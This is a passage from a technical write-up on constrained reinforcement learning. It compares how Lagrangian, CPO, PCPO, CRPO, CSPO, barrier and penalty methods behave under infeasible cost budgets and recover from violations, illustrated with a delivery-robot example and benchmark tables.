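The right-hand side keeps falling as λ grows, so D has no minimum. Paternain and colleagues note that the dual value of an infeasible problem is −∞ and that its multiplier is infinite. For the delivery robot with a budget of 0.5, D(λ) equals 6 − 0.5λ once λ exceeds 4/3, so the dual update keeps increasing λ forever. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes the usual procedure as increasing λ slowly until the constraint is satisfied, which never happens here.

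With a step size of 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the robot takes the fast route for four rounds. Each round is 3.5 over budget, so λ rises by 0.35 each time and reaches 1.4. The robot then switches to the slow route. Even this route, the best available, is 0.5 over budget, so λ rises by 0.05 in every later round.

| Updates | λ | Reward's share of the weight | Cost error that makes the idle stop look better |
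|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 42% | 2.9 contacts |
| 100 | 6.2 | 14% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 51.2 | 1.9% | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 501.2 | 0.2% | 0.008 |

Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ would otherwise cause excessively large policy updates. This gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ), so when λ is large, reward has almost no influence on the updates.

The last column shows why that matters. The idle stop always earns 4 units less reward than the slow route, so a robot with exact figures would never choose it. A robot that learns from samples makes errors in its cost estimates, and λ multiplies them. After 1,000 updates, overestimating the slow route's cost by 0.08 contacts is enough to make the idle stop look better. In the log, cost drops quickly to 1 and stays there while λ climbs in a straight line. Reward holds at 6 for a while, then may drift towards 2.

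Conflicting budgets produce a less obvious pattern. The patrol robot from the previous section had to spend at least 60% of its time in each of two separate areas. While it is in area A, the multiplier for area B rises until the robot moves to B. The multiplier for A then rises until the robot moves back. Each cost is within its budget about half the time, so neither budget looks impossible to meet. But the two costs together exceed the combined budgets by at least 0.2 per step, so the sum of the multipliers rises by at least 0.2 times the step size in every round. An engineer with several budgets should therefore plot that sum as well as the separate multipliers.

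### The slow return after a correction

Suppose somebody notices the mistake after 1,000 updates and raises the budget to 2. The slow route's cost is now 1 below the budget, so λ falls by 0.1 per update. The robot doesn't use the fast route again until λ drops from 51.2 to below 4/3, which takes 499 updates. Until then it earns 6 per trip when it could average 7.33.

The delay is roughly

updates under the old budget × (d_min − old budget)/(new budget − d_min).

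The step size cancels out, so a larger one doesn't shorten the delay. A cautious correction makes the delay much longer. With a new budget of 1.1, the robot needs 4,987 updates, about five times as long as the original mistake lasted. With a new budget of exactly 1, λ never comes down, because the slow route uses up the whole budget. The robot then meets its limit, but reward stays at 1.9% of the weight.

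Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, criticise Lagrangian methods for this kind of delay even when the budget is feasible. After the policy is back within the limit, λ can take many more rounds to fall, and meanwhile the agent collects samples without improving its reward. An infeasible budget lengthens the delay because λ keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds the limit.

The simplest remedy is to reset λ whenever the budget changes. If λ were reset to 0, the robot would take the fast route for seven rounds, at a cost of 4 each. If λ were instead reset to its value when the cost first levelled off, here 1.4, the robot would return to the fast route after one update, without that burst of contacts.

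### Putting a cap on λ

An engineer can also cap λ. With a cap of 5, the robot's λ stops rising after 76 updates, reward keeps a sixth of the weight, and the robot takes 37 updates to return to the fast route after the correction. OmniSafe's documentation page lists the cost limit, starting value, learning rate and optimiser as settings for λ, but no cap.

A cap on the multiplier λ may be too low for a budget the agent could have met. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* proves a guarantee when λ is restricted to the range from 0 to U, but only if U is larger than the optimal multiplier. The number of rounds needed for the proof grows with U², and also grows as U gets closer to the optimal multiplier. An impossible budget has no finite optimal multiplier, so no cap satisfies the condition.

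If the designers know a policy π̄ that meets the budget with a margin ξ, they can set a safe cap on λ using the earlier upper bound on the optimal multiplier, (V*(d) − J(π̄))/ξ. V*(d) is usually unknown, but they can substitute the reward of an agent trained without a limit, which V*(d) never exceeds. For the robot with a budget of 2, this gives (10 − 6)/1 = 4, so a cap of 5 is high enough. The calculation depends on the units of reward. If the company multiplied every reward by 10, the robot would need a λ of 13.3 to leave the fast route, so a cap of 5 would keep it on that route.

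Another way to choose the cap is by experiment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adapt to a task from the record of their earlier episodes, without retraining, while λ changes from one episode to the next. The researchers tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and set the cap at the largest one before average reward fell to 75% or less of its level at λ = 0. The caps ranged from 1 in a small search task to 30 in two of the robot tasks. On average, λ peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap and then declined slowly, so the caps probably made little difference in most runs.

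This rule protects reward, but it can fail badly when a budget needs a high λ. The delivery robot earns 10 when λ is 0.3 or 1, and 6 when λ is 3. Because 6 is below 75% of 10, the rule would cap λ at 1. The robot would then always take the fast route and average 4 contacts per trip under any budget, including the feasible budget of 2.

Capping λ also makes the training log harder to interpret. When λ stays at its cap, training looks as if it has converged, and only comparing the cost with the budget shows that the policy is still over budget. Recording how often λ is at its cap is therefore useful.

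### Controlling λ more tightly

The proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, which Stooke and colleagues use to damp the swings in λ, is

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂),

where Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the running total of Δ, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost. The constants K set the strength of each term. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary dual update.

Under an impossible budget, the running total I still grows forever, because the algorithm stops it from going below zero but sets no upper limit. With K_P = 1, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0, the robot's λ is 51.4 after 1,000 updates, about the same as before. When the budget changes to 2, the proportional term drops by 1.5 at once, but I still has to fall, and the robot needs 486 updates to return to the fast route instead of 499. Control engineers call this integral windup and commonly limit I to prevent it.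 Like a cap on λ, that limit may be too low for a demanding but feasible budget.

Raising K_I instead is a poor alternative. Stooke and colleagues tried this with a four-legged robot in a button-pressing task. With K_I at 0.1, the cost followed the limit closely, but λ swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. With K_I at 0.001 and a proportional term added, λ stayed fairly steady and the robot could improve its reward in every round.

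PID control makes an impossible budget easier to spot, because without the swings it is clearer that the cost is staying above the budget. It is uncertain how much PID control improves training in general. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary dual update, even after considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded was 83 with PID control and 64 without it.

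*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The paper shows that the ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this method and reports better results in simulation. The method may well help when the budget is feasible, but if no policy meets the budget, the controller cannot bring the cost down to it, however well it estimates the disturbances.

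### Normalising the multipliers

Roy and colleagues keep the weights bounded by making them sum to 1. Each constraint k has a parameter z_k, and its multiplier is

λ_k = exp(z_k)/(exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

where a₀ is a constant. Reward gets whatever weight is left over, λ₀ = 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_K). A constraint that the agent keeps violating can take almost all of the weight, but it can't make the updates arbitrarily large. Roy and colleagues explain why they prefer this to holding λ down. A multiplier has to be able to outgrow the reward, they say, to guarantee that the agent eventually concentrates on the constraint.

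One experiment compared ordinary and normalised multipliers under an impossible constraint. A simulated game character had to reach a goal without ever touching the ground. After 7.5 million steps, a constraint that the character could meet replaced the impossible one, and training continued for another 2.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the multiplier λ kept growing, the error of the networks that predict future reward and cost diverged, and performance collapsed completely. With normalised multipliers, both λ and the prediction error stayed bounded.

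The experiment is good evidence that an impossible constraint can ruin a neural network's training and that normalisation prevents this. But normalisation does not restore reward's influence. Suppose the delivery robot starts with equal weights on reward and cost and takes ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1 on z. After 1,000 updates under a budget of 0.5, cost has about 44 times the weight of reward, which leaves reward with 2.2% of the total. Once the budget is corrected to 2, the robot needs about 500 updates to use the fast route again, almost exactly as many as without normalisation. Roy and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each step, so their timing would differ.

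With a single constraint, the normalised weights have the same form as the ones Stooke and colleagues get by dividing by 1 + λ. Roy and colleagues compared their method only with multipliers without this scaling, so the simpler division might have prevented the collapse too. With several constraints, the agent may start to violate limits it could have met, because the weights share a total and one impossible constraint takes weight away from the feasible ones as well as from reward.

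### Giving the task a constraint of its own

Feasible limits can also stop an agent from learning its task, as happened to Roy and colleagues' game character under five constraints. If the reward and the constraints start with equal weights, the reward has a sixth of the total weight, and its share shrinks whenever the character violates a constraint. Once the character has found a safe but useless behaviour, it can rarely move towards the goal without breaking a limit.

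The added constraint on success helps because its multiplier grows along with the others while the character fails. Success is rare early in training, though, so this constraint alone gives the agent little to learn from. Roy and colleagues therefore let the ordinary reward, which also pays for getting closer to the goal, borrow that multiplier. The weight on reward becomes

max(λ₀, λ_success),

and they call the result a bootstrap constraint.

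The limits on lava, energy and looking away from the marker were the same as in the test of hand-tuned penalties. The character could also exceed the speed limit on at most 1% of steps and be off the ground on at most 40%. In runs of 10 million steps, the bootstrap version improved much faster than the success constraint alone. Training took up to 50 million steps in a far larger world with buildings, mountains and jump-pads. In that world, the character had to succeed in 80% of episodes under four other constraints, including one that allowed lava on only 0.1% of steps. It learned to do the task and respect the constraints.

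The method helps when a good policy exists but the agent would have to break some limits while learning it. If no such policy exists, a success constraint adds another constraint the agent can't meet. For example, if the delivery robot had a budget of 2 and a required reward of 8, no policy could satisfy both constraints, so both multipliers would grow without limit.

### Reading infeasibility from λ

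Some researchers use the growth of λ to detect infeasibility. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to learn a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state, and require the expected cost from each state to be within the limit. They show that λ(s) tends to zero in states where the expected cost is below the limit, to a finite value where it is exactly at the limit, and to infinity where no policy can meet the limit.

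In their example, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, a collision is certain and λ(s) keeps rising throughout training. If it is 50 metres away, λ(s) can settle. A single λ for the whole problem would combine these states, so the engineer could not see which ones made it rise. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses the same classification to plan the motion of self-driving cars.

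λ(s) can't reach infinity in a finite run, so both methods treat it as infinite above a threshold that the designers choose. This makes the classification less certain than the theory suggests. Under the ordinary dual update, as long as λ doesn't hit zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the total excess cost so far. With a step size of 0.1, the delivery robot's total excess of 512 after 1,000 updates adds 51.2 to λ. A high λ(s) therefore shows that violations have gone on for a long time, which can also happen in a feasible state where the agent is slow to learn.

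### Methods that ignore reward until the budget is met

CPO recomputes its multipliers at every update, so they can't build up. When no policy can meet the budget, every update is a recovery step (the next section gives the formula), and reward has no influence.

Suppose again that one update can move at most a fifth of the delivery robot's trips to another route. Starting on the fast route, the robot lowers its cost from 4 to 1 in five updates. But the slow route has the same cost with or without an idle stop, so a recovery step doesn't favor either version. If the robot ends up using both equally, it earns 4 per trip instead of 6, and further training won't correct this. Wagner and colleagues' SB-TRPO is an exception, because it picks the higher reward when costs are equal.

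CPO adjusts to a corrected budget much faster than Lagrangian methods do. If the robot is taking the slow route when the budget changes to 2, the next update can move some trips to the fast route. After two updates, the robot reaches the best mix, with a third of its trips on the fast route.

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), switches between two ordinary updates. If every estimated cost is at most d + η, where η is a small tolerance, it adds the current policy to a list and takes a step to raise reward. Otherwise it takes a step to lower one of the costs above that limit. At the end, it picks a policy at random from the list.

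With a budget of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm never takes a reward step for the delivery robot. The list stays empty, so there is no policy to return, and an engineer can at least see that something is wrong. But noise in the cost estimates can hide the problem. If the estimate for the slow route varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, it will fall below the 0.6 limit in about 23 of every 1,000 rounds. The algorithm then adds policies to the list and returns one of them as if it had met the budget. An engineer should therefore measure the returned policy's cost again on new episodes.

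The tolerance can also hide a small shortfall in the budget. With a budget of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the slow route passes even though its cost of 1 exceeds the budget. Xu and colleagues found that performance changed little over a wide range of tolerances, but when the budget is near d_min, the tolerance can determine whether the algorithm treats the problem as feasible.

### Barrier methods

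A barrier method adds a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit from below. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add the term

log(d − J_C(π))/t

to the objective, where t is a positive constant. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so this objective exists only for policies with a cost below d. Under an impossible budget there are no such policies, and training has no valid starting point. In practice, the software may stop with an error or fill the log with "not a number".

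That symptom doesn't prove the budget is impossible. A robot that starts on the fast route with a budget of 2 gets the same error because its cost of 4 is over the limit, even though the slow route is within budget. Stooke and colleagues warn that this can be a problem when the agent begins with random behaviour or when cost estimates are noisy.

Liu and colleagues prove that when a strictly feasible policy exists, the method's loss of reward is at most m/t, where m is the number of constraints. The barrier acts like a multiplier of 1/(t × room), where room is the distance to the limit. With t = 20 and a budget of 2, the delivery robot settles where this multiplier equals 4/3. That leaves 0.0375 units of the budget unused and loses 0.05 units of reward, equal to the bound of 1/20. A larger t reduces this loss, but *CSPO* (2026) points out that it also makes the gradients steeper near the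 limit.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the logarithm with a straight line just before the limit. The line continues beyond the limit, so the objective is defined for every policy, which removes the problem of the starting point. The line has a constant slope τ, so over budget the barrier acts like a fixed penalty of τ per unit of cost. With a budget of 0.5, the delivery robot takes the slow route if τ is above 4/3 and the fast route if τ is smaller.

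They also state that a Lagrangian method's total violations exceed their method's by a gap that grows without limit as training continues. This can't be true when no policy can meet the budget. With τ = 20, both methods would soon send the robot along the slow route in every round. Each would then exceed the budget by 0.5 per round, so the gap would stop growing.

### Fixed penalties

An agent with a fixed penalty has no budget in its objective, so it trains the same way whether or not the budget can be met. With a penalty of 2 per contact, the delivery robot takes the slow route. Its reward and cost level off, and the log shows no sign of a problem. The only way to find out that the robot exceeds its budget of 0.5 is to compare the budget with the measured cost. Whoever chose the penalty has in effect decided how far the robot may exceed its budget, probably without knowing it.

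The resulting robot may still be better than one from a method that tries to enforce the limit. Reward keeps a third of the weight, so an estimate would have to be off by 2 contacts before the idle stop looked better. Choosing such a penalty weight openly is one way to relax a budget, and a later section covers it. When the weight arises by accident, the people who set the budget don't see that the robot exceeds it.

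### The robot under each method

The table compares what happens to the delivery robot over 1,000 updates with a budget of 0.5, and how long it takes to return to the fast route after the budget is corrected to 2.

| Method | Reward's weight after 1,000 updates | Updates before the fast route returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dual update | 1.9% | 499 |
| Dual update with λ capped at 5 | 17% | 37 |
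| PID control (K_P = 1, K_I = 0.1) | 1.9% | 486 |
| Normalised multipliers | 2.2% | About 500 |
| CPO | None | 1 |
| CRPO | None | 1 |
| Logarithmic barrier | Undefined | Training can't start until the robot has a policy with a cost below 2 |
| Fixed penalty of 2 | 33% | Never |

For an engineer who wants to keep using a Lagrangian method, the best choice is to set a high enough cap on λ or to reset it. CPO and CRPO recover fastest once the budget is corrected, but while it is infeasible they are the most likely to lose reward without reducing cost.

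### Telling an impossible budget from slow learning

A rising λ is weak evidence by itself that no policy meets the budget, because λ only adds up the excess cost already in the log. Suppose an agent can meet its budget, and its excess cost starts at 2 and shrinks by 1% per round. With a step size of 0.1, λ climbs towards 20 before levelling off, and for the first few dozen rounds its curve is hard to tell from a straight line. It is more useful to check whether the cost still falls when λ increases.

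Cost can stay flat and λ can rise in a straight line even under a feasible budget, if the agent has settled into a poor policy or its random exploration causes a few contacts in every episode. The last two rows of the table help to identify these cases, but only a lower bound on cost, such as one from a linear program, can prove that a budget is infeasible.

| What to check | Impossible budget | Slow learning |
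|---|---|---|
| Cost over the last few hundred updates | Flat and above the budget | Still falling, perhaps slowly |
| Cost after λ has doubled | About the same | Lower |
| λ under the ordinary dual update | Rises in a straight line | Rises more and more slowly |
| λ under a cap | Stays at the cap while cost is flat | May reach the cap, but cost keeps falling |
| Sum of multipliers with several budgets | Rises steadily while the costs take turns over their limits | Levels off |
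| Share of CPO or CRPO updates that only lower cost | Stays near 100% | Falls once the agent gets within its budget |
| Final cost with different random seeds | Nearly the same | Often different |
| Training on cost alone, with exploration off during testing | Stops above the budget | Gets below the budget |

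## Bringing a violating policy back during training

A policy can exceed a budget that other policies meet. The delivery robot exceeds a budget of 2 if it takes the fast route on more than a third of its trips, and it can get back within budget by taking the slow route more often. Training methods differ in how soon they bring such a policy back within budget, how much extra cost it incurs in the meantime and how much reward it gives up.

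### How a policy ends up over budget

A policy sometimes exceeds its cost budget at the start of training. This can happen when its network has random weights or when engineers first trained it on reward alone.

Sampling error can also push a policy over budget, because the algorithm estimates cost from a batch of episodes and the estimate may be too low. If the robot's true average is 2.05 contacts and each batch contains 100 trips, the robot appears to be within budget in more than a third of batches, and the algorithm keeps raising reward.

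The updates themselves are approximate too. CPO predicts a new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited. For updates that should meet the limit according to this prediction, Achiam and colleagues prove that

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the size of the trust region. The term ε_C is the most that a single action from the new policy changes expected future cost, on average, in any state. With their settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the permitted excess is about 5,600 times ε_C, so the bound gives little practical protection. They therefore added the padded cost described earlier as a safety margin. It made up for almost all of the approximation error, though CPO nearly met the limit without it.

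### CPO's recovery step

Let θ be the policy network's parameters, θₖ their current values and x = θ − θₖ the change that an update makes. CPO estimates four quantities from each batch:

- g, the gradient of expected reward with respect to θ;
- b, the gradient of expected cost;
- c = J_C(πₖ) − d, the current excess over the budget;
- H, a matrix that translates a change in parameters into a change in the policy's action probabilities. It is the second derivative of the average KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

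The ordinary update solves

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The first condition is the linearised cost limit and the second is the trust region. To see whether any x meets both, find the largest predicted fall in cost inside the trust region by minimising bᵀx. At the minimum, the trust-region condition holds with equality and b + μHx = 0 for some μ > 0, so x = −H⁻¹b/μ. Putting this into ½xᵀHx = δ gives μ = √(bᵀH⁻¹b/2δ), and therefore

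x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b.

This change lowers the predicted cost by √(2δ · bᵀH⁻¹b). If the excess c is no larger than that, CPO can return to the limit in one update and chooses the return with the highest predicted reward. If c is larger, no update in the trust region meets the linearised limit, and CPO uses the x above as its recovery step:

θ = θₖ − √(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b.

Achiam and colleagues justify this direction as a limiting case. As c grows towards the threshold, the set of acceptable updates shrinks to a single point, the recovery step. Their supplement omits the factor ½ from the trust region, so the δ in its feasibility test corresponds to 2δ here.

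A line search then shortens the step until estimates from the batch show that it meets the required conditions. In an ordinary update, these are the cost limit and the trust region. During recovery, the step cannot meet the cost limit, so a workable check is that the estimated cost falls and the policy stays inside the trust region.

The reward gradient g does not appear in the recovery step. The predicted change in reward is

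−√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · gᵀH⁻¹b,

which is negative whenever the changes that raise cost also raise reward. It can be positive if lower cost happens to help the task.

Suppose the delivery robot always goes fast and one update can move at most a fifth of its trips to another route. Three recovery steps reduce its cost from 4 to 3.4, 2.8 and then 2.2. One update can remove the remaining excess of 0.2, so the fourth is an ordinary update and ends at exactly 2. If the recovery steps divide the slower trips evenly between the two slow routes, the robot returns to its budget with a reward of 6.67 and needs a fifth update to reach 7.33. Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO, described earlier, to reduce this kind of reward loss.

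### CPO against the dual update

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with the ordinary dual update on five tasks. In three of them, a point mass, a four-legged ant and a humanoid moved around a circle. In the other two, a point mass and an ant collected apples for reward and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb they touched, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 per episode. The dual method used the same trust region and line search as CPO, and the better of two step sizes for λ.

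CPO held its cost close to the limit on all five tasks, and almost exactly at it on the two point-mass tasks. The dual method usually finished within the limit but exceeded it at times during training. The clearest case was the cost spike in Ant-Circle described earlier, when λ lagged behind the ant's new ability to run. CPO avoids this lag because it doesn't carry λ over from one update to the next.

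One way to try to prevent such spikes is to start λ high. On the point-mass tasks, starting it at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but substantially reduced reward. Achiam and colleagues add that a high start isn't a general remedy, because λ may have fallen by the time the agent discovers a costly new behaviour, as it could in Ant-Circle.

That argument is sound, but the experiment is extreme. The step size was 0.01 and the budget in Point-Circle was 5, so λ could fall by at most 0.05 per update and would have taken at least 20,000 updates to reach zero. In Point-Gather, where the budget was 0.1, it would have taken at least a million. The result shows what happens when λ stays huge, but it doesn't rule out starting with a more moderate λ.

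Later tests are less favourable to CPO. *CSPO* compares methods on nine tasks with a cost budget of 25. CPO finished with costs of 26.9 on Point Goal, 27.4 on Car Goal and 33.3 on Car Button, while PPO-Lagrangian finished with 22.0, 26.8 and 25.8 on the same tasks.

### Projection onto the allowed set

Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, criticise CPO's recovery as slow. Their algorithm, PCPO, has no separate recovery mode. Every update has two parts:

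1. Take the best step for reward inside the trust region and ignore cost. Call this step u.
2. If the result breaks the linearised limit, move to the nearest parameters that meet it.

In the notation above, the update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + u − max(0, (bᵀu + c)/(bᵀL⁻¹b)) · L⁻¹b,

with u = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) · H⁻¹g. The matrix L defines "nearest". Setting L = H measures distance by the change in action probabilities, and setting L to the identity matrix measures it by the change in parameters. With several limits, PCPO projects onto each in turn.

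The trust region restricts the first part but not the second, so the projection is as long as the excess requires. The delivery robot's cost is linear in its route shares, and one exact projection onto those shares would take it from a cost of 4 straight to 2. A neural network's cost is only approximately linear, and the approximation gets worse with distance. The worst-case bound for PCPO reflects this. It has the same form as CPO's, but with δ replaced by

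δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b)

when the policy starts over budget. If the excess is three times what CPO could remove in one update, this comes to 10δ, which makes the bound about 3.2 times as loose, other things equal.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on the circle and gathering tasks and on two traffic problems. In one, the agent controlled traffic lights, with a limit on how long a light could stay red. In the other, it controlled self-driving cars at a bottleneck, with a limit on how long human drivers had to drive slowly. They report 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward, averaged over the tasks. For the same improvement in reward, PCPO had 66 times less violation than CPO on Point-Circle and 15 times less on Point-Gather.

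Their settings put CPO at a disadvantage, though. They used δ = 0.0001 for every algorithm, a hundredth of the value in CPO's own experiments. The length of a recovery step is proportional to √δ, so CPO's steps were about a tenth as long as they would have been with the original value, while δ did not limit PCPO's projections. In *CSPO*'s comparison, both algorithms stayed within budget on the ant and humanoid running tasks, but PCPO earned 43% and 24% less reward than CPO, respectively.

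PCPO stayed closer to the cost limit when it measured distance between policy parameters, but this also made its reward fluctuate on three of the tasks.

### Alternating between reward and cost

Xu and colleagues' CRPO switches between the cost steps and reward steps described in the previous section. Engineers can use almost any standard algorithm for both kinds of step, including PPO and SAC, and have no multiplier to tune.

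CRPO's simpler updates are less precise near the limit. When the robot's cost is 2.2, CPO can aim for exactly 2, but CRPO takes a full step to reduce cost. With a tolerance of 0.1 and steps that move a fifth of the trips, the robot's cost drops to 1.6, returns to 2.2 after a reward step, and keeps alternating. The final policy comes only from rounds within the tolerance, so its cost is 1.6 and its reward is at most 6.8, although 7.33 is achievable. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation but slow the first return to the limit.

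### Recovery when the limit is a long-run average

Discounting gives later contacts less weight, so a recovery step can look successful when it only postpones them. A robot that runs for months will still make as many contacts per day as before. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the general point that discounted costs steer the search towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

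*ACPO* (2023) presents Average-Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm related to CPO that limits the long-run average cost per step. CPO's guarantee doesn't carry over to that setting. Multiplying its bound by 1 − γ converts the discounted total into a per-step average, but the permitted excess still contains 1/(1 − γ) and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. ACPO therefore uses new bounds for average costs. Its recovery rule has an adjustable parameter t, and setting t = 1 gives CPO's recovery rule.

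### CSPO: a correction that depends on the slope

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) keeps the dual update but adds a second, faster response to violations. It starts from the smallest change in parameters that would reach the linearised limit,

x = −(c/‖b‖²) · b,

which is PCPO's parameter-distance projection without the reward step. When cost responds strongly to the parameters, b is large and a short move is enough. When cost responds weakly, the policy has to move further.

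CSPO turns this into a temporary addition to the multiplier. The weight on cost becomes

λ + α · max(0, c)/(‖b‖² + ε),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The extra term appears as soon as the policy crosses the limit and disappears once it returns, so it leaves nothing to unwind. At α = 0, the method is PPO-Lagrangian.

In the derivation, α is the fraction of the excess to remove in one update. In practice the learning rate also scales the step, so α is better understood as controlling how strongly each update pushes the policy back toward meeting the constraint. *CSPO* proves that a small enough step lowers cost when the excess is above a threshold proportional to 1/α. Below the threshold, cost may still fall, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

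The experiments covered nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps. The value of α was 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running and swimming. The table gives the average number of 20,000-step epochs a policy took to return below the limit after crossing it. APPO adds a quadratic penalty to the dual update but does not use the slope.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PID control | PPO-Lagrangian |
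|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Point Button | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Car Goal | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Car Button | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 26.3 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 20.7 |
| Swimmer | 4.4 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 8.7 |

CSPO recovered from constraint violations faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task, but APPO was faster than CSPO on three of the running tasks. *CSPO* attributes its slower recovery on those tasks to deliberate caution where the cost function is steep. On HalfCheetah, recovery took 7.5 epochs from steep regions and 4.2 from flat ones.

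CSPO finished within budget on all nine tasks. On Point Goal it earned 23.8, compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. On HalfCheetah, however, FOCOPS also met the limit and earned 2,871, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

Returning to the budget faster did not always reduce the total time spent over it. On Ant, *CSPO* reports about 122 "violations" for both CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian. These must be epochs over the limit, because 122 crossings at CSPO's average recovery time of 5.2 epochs would take more than 630 epochs, and a run has only 500. Dividing the violations by each method's average recovery time suggests that CSPO crossed the limit roughly 24 times briefly and PPO-Lagrangian about 9 times for longer. On Point Button, CSPO spent more epochs over budget than PPO-Lagrangian, 104 against 83. CSPO clearly shortens each period over budget, but the evidence that it reduces repeated crossings is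 weaker.

*CSPO* recommends a high α where violations are sudden and large. It also tests setting α automatically to the excess cost divided by the budget, up to a maximum of 1. This controlled cost about as well as a tuned value but did not consistently improve reward.

### FCPO: keeping reward in the recovery update

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for a recovery mode in a different way. Their algorithm, FCPO, charges a fixed penalty σ for each unit of excess. With the linear approximations used above, each update solves

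maximise gᵀx − σ · max(0, c + bᵀx) subject to ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

This problem has a solution no matter how far the policy is over budget. The objective also still includes reward, so when several changes cut cost equally, FCPO chooses the one that preserves the most reward. With σ = 5, the delivery robot gets back within budget in four updates, as it does under CPO, but it never uses the idle stop and reaches a cost of 2 with the full reward of 7.33.

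The penalty σ has to be at least as large as the optimal multiplier, which is 4/3 for the robot, so with σ = 1 the robot would stay on the fast route. Sun and colleagues prove that if σ is large enough, the excess never grows from one update to the next, whatever the starting policy. Their proof covers an idealised version of the method that takes very small steps.

The practical version uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into three easier updates and repeats them. The first improves the policy, the second adjusts a variable that tracks how far each cost is below or above its limit, and the third adjusts the multipliers. The resulting weight on cost depends on the accumulated error, the current error and the predicted change, much as in PID control.

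Sun and colleagues trained FCPO and four other algorithms on eight tasks with a cost budget of 25. They tested each trained policy with ten random seeds and no exploration noise. FCPO had the highest reward on all eight tasks and stayed within the budget on six.

| Task | FCPO reward | FCPO cost | CPO reward | CPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 96.2 | 13.7 | 87.0 | 15.0 |
| Point Goal | 21.3 | 29.8 | 20.0 | 26.5 |
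| Car Goal | 24.0 | 31.4 | 22.5 | 30.3 |
| Ant | 3,336 | 17.1 | 3,031 | 14.3 |
| Swimmer | 147.4 | 19.4 | 39.5 | 26.7 |
| Humanoid | 6,620 | 5.9 | 6,388 | 0.2 |

On the two Goal tasks, FCPO had the highest cost of all five algorithms. Raising the penalty σ from 5 to 40 only lowered the cost on Point Goal from 30.9 to 27.3 and left Car Goal at about 30. The budget can probably be met, since CSPO reached a cost of 23.7 on a task of the same name.

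The test seeds also varied the trials of one trained policy, so the narrow error ranges don't show how much FCPO's results would vary between training runs. CPO and P3O, another penalty method, have identical rewards, costs and error ranges on Car Circle, which looks like a copying error. Although the theory is about recovery, Sun and colleagues report no recovery times, so their results can't show whether FCPO recovers faster than CSPO.

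### What to measure

Final reward and cost can hide a long or damaging recovery. Four further measurements describe it:

- **Time to return.** Count environment steps from the crossing until the policy is back within budget, because updates use different amounts of data in different algorithms. Include violations that are still open when training ends, or slow methods will look fast.
- **Total excess cost.** Add up nₖ · max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d) over all rounds, where nₖ is the number of episodes in round k. On real hardware, this is the expected number of contacts beyond what the budget allowed.
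- **Reward lost.** Compare reward after the return with the best known reward within the budget. *CSPO* instead divides reward after recovery by reward before it. For the robot, a perfect recovery would score 7.33/10 = 0.73, because the earlier reward depended on breaking the limit. The ratio also becomes unstable when rewards are near zero, as on Car Button.
- **Repeated crossings.** Count separate excursions as well as the total time over budget.

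The next table gives these measurements for the delivery robot. The robot starts on the fast route with a budget of 2 and makes 1,000 trips per round. Each update, except PCPO's projection, can move at most a fifth of the trips to another route. Costs are exact, and steps that ignore reward split the slower trips evenly between the two slow routes. The dual update starts at λ = 0 with a step size of 0.1.

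| Method | Updates to return | Extra contacts before return | Reward on return | Further crossings in 30 rounds |
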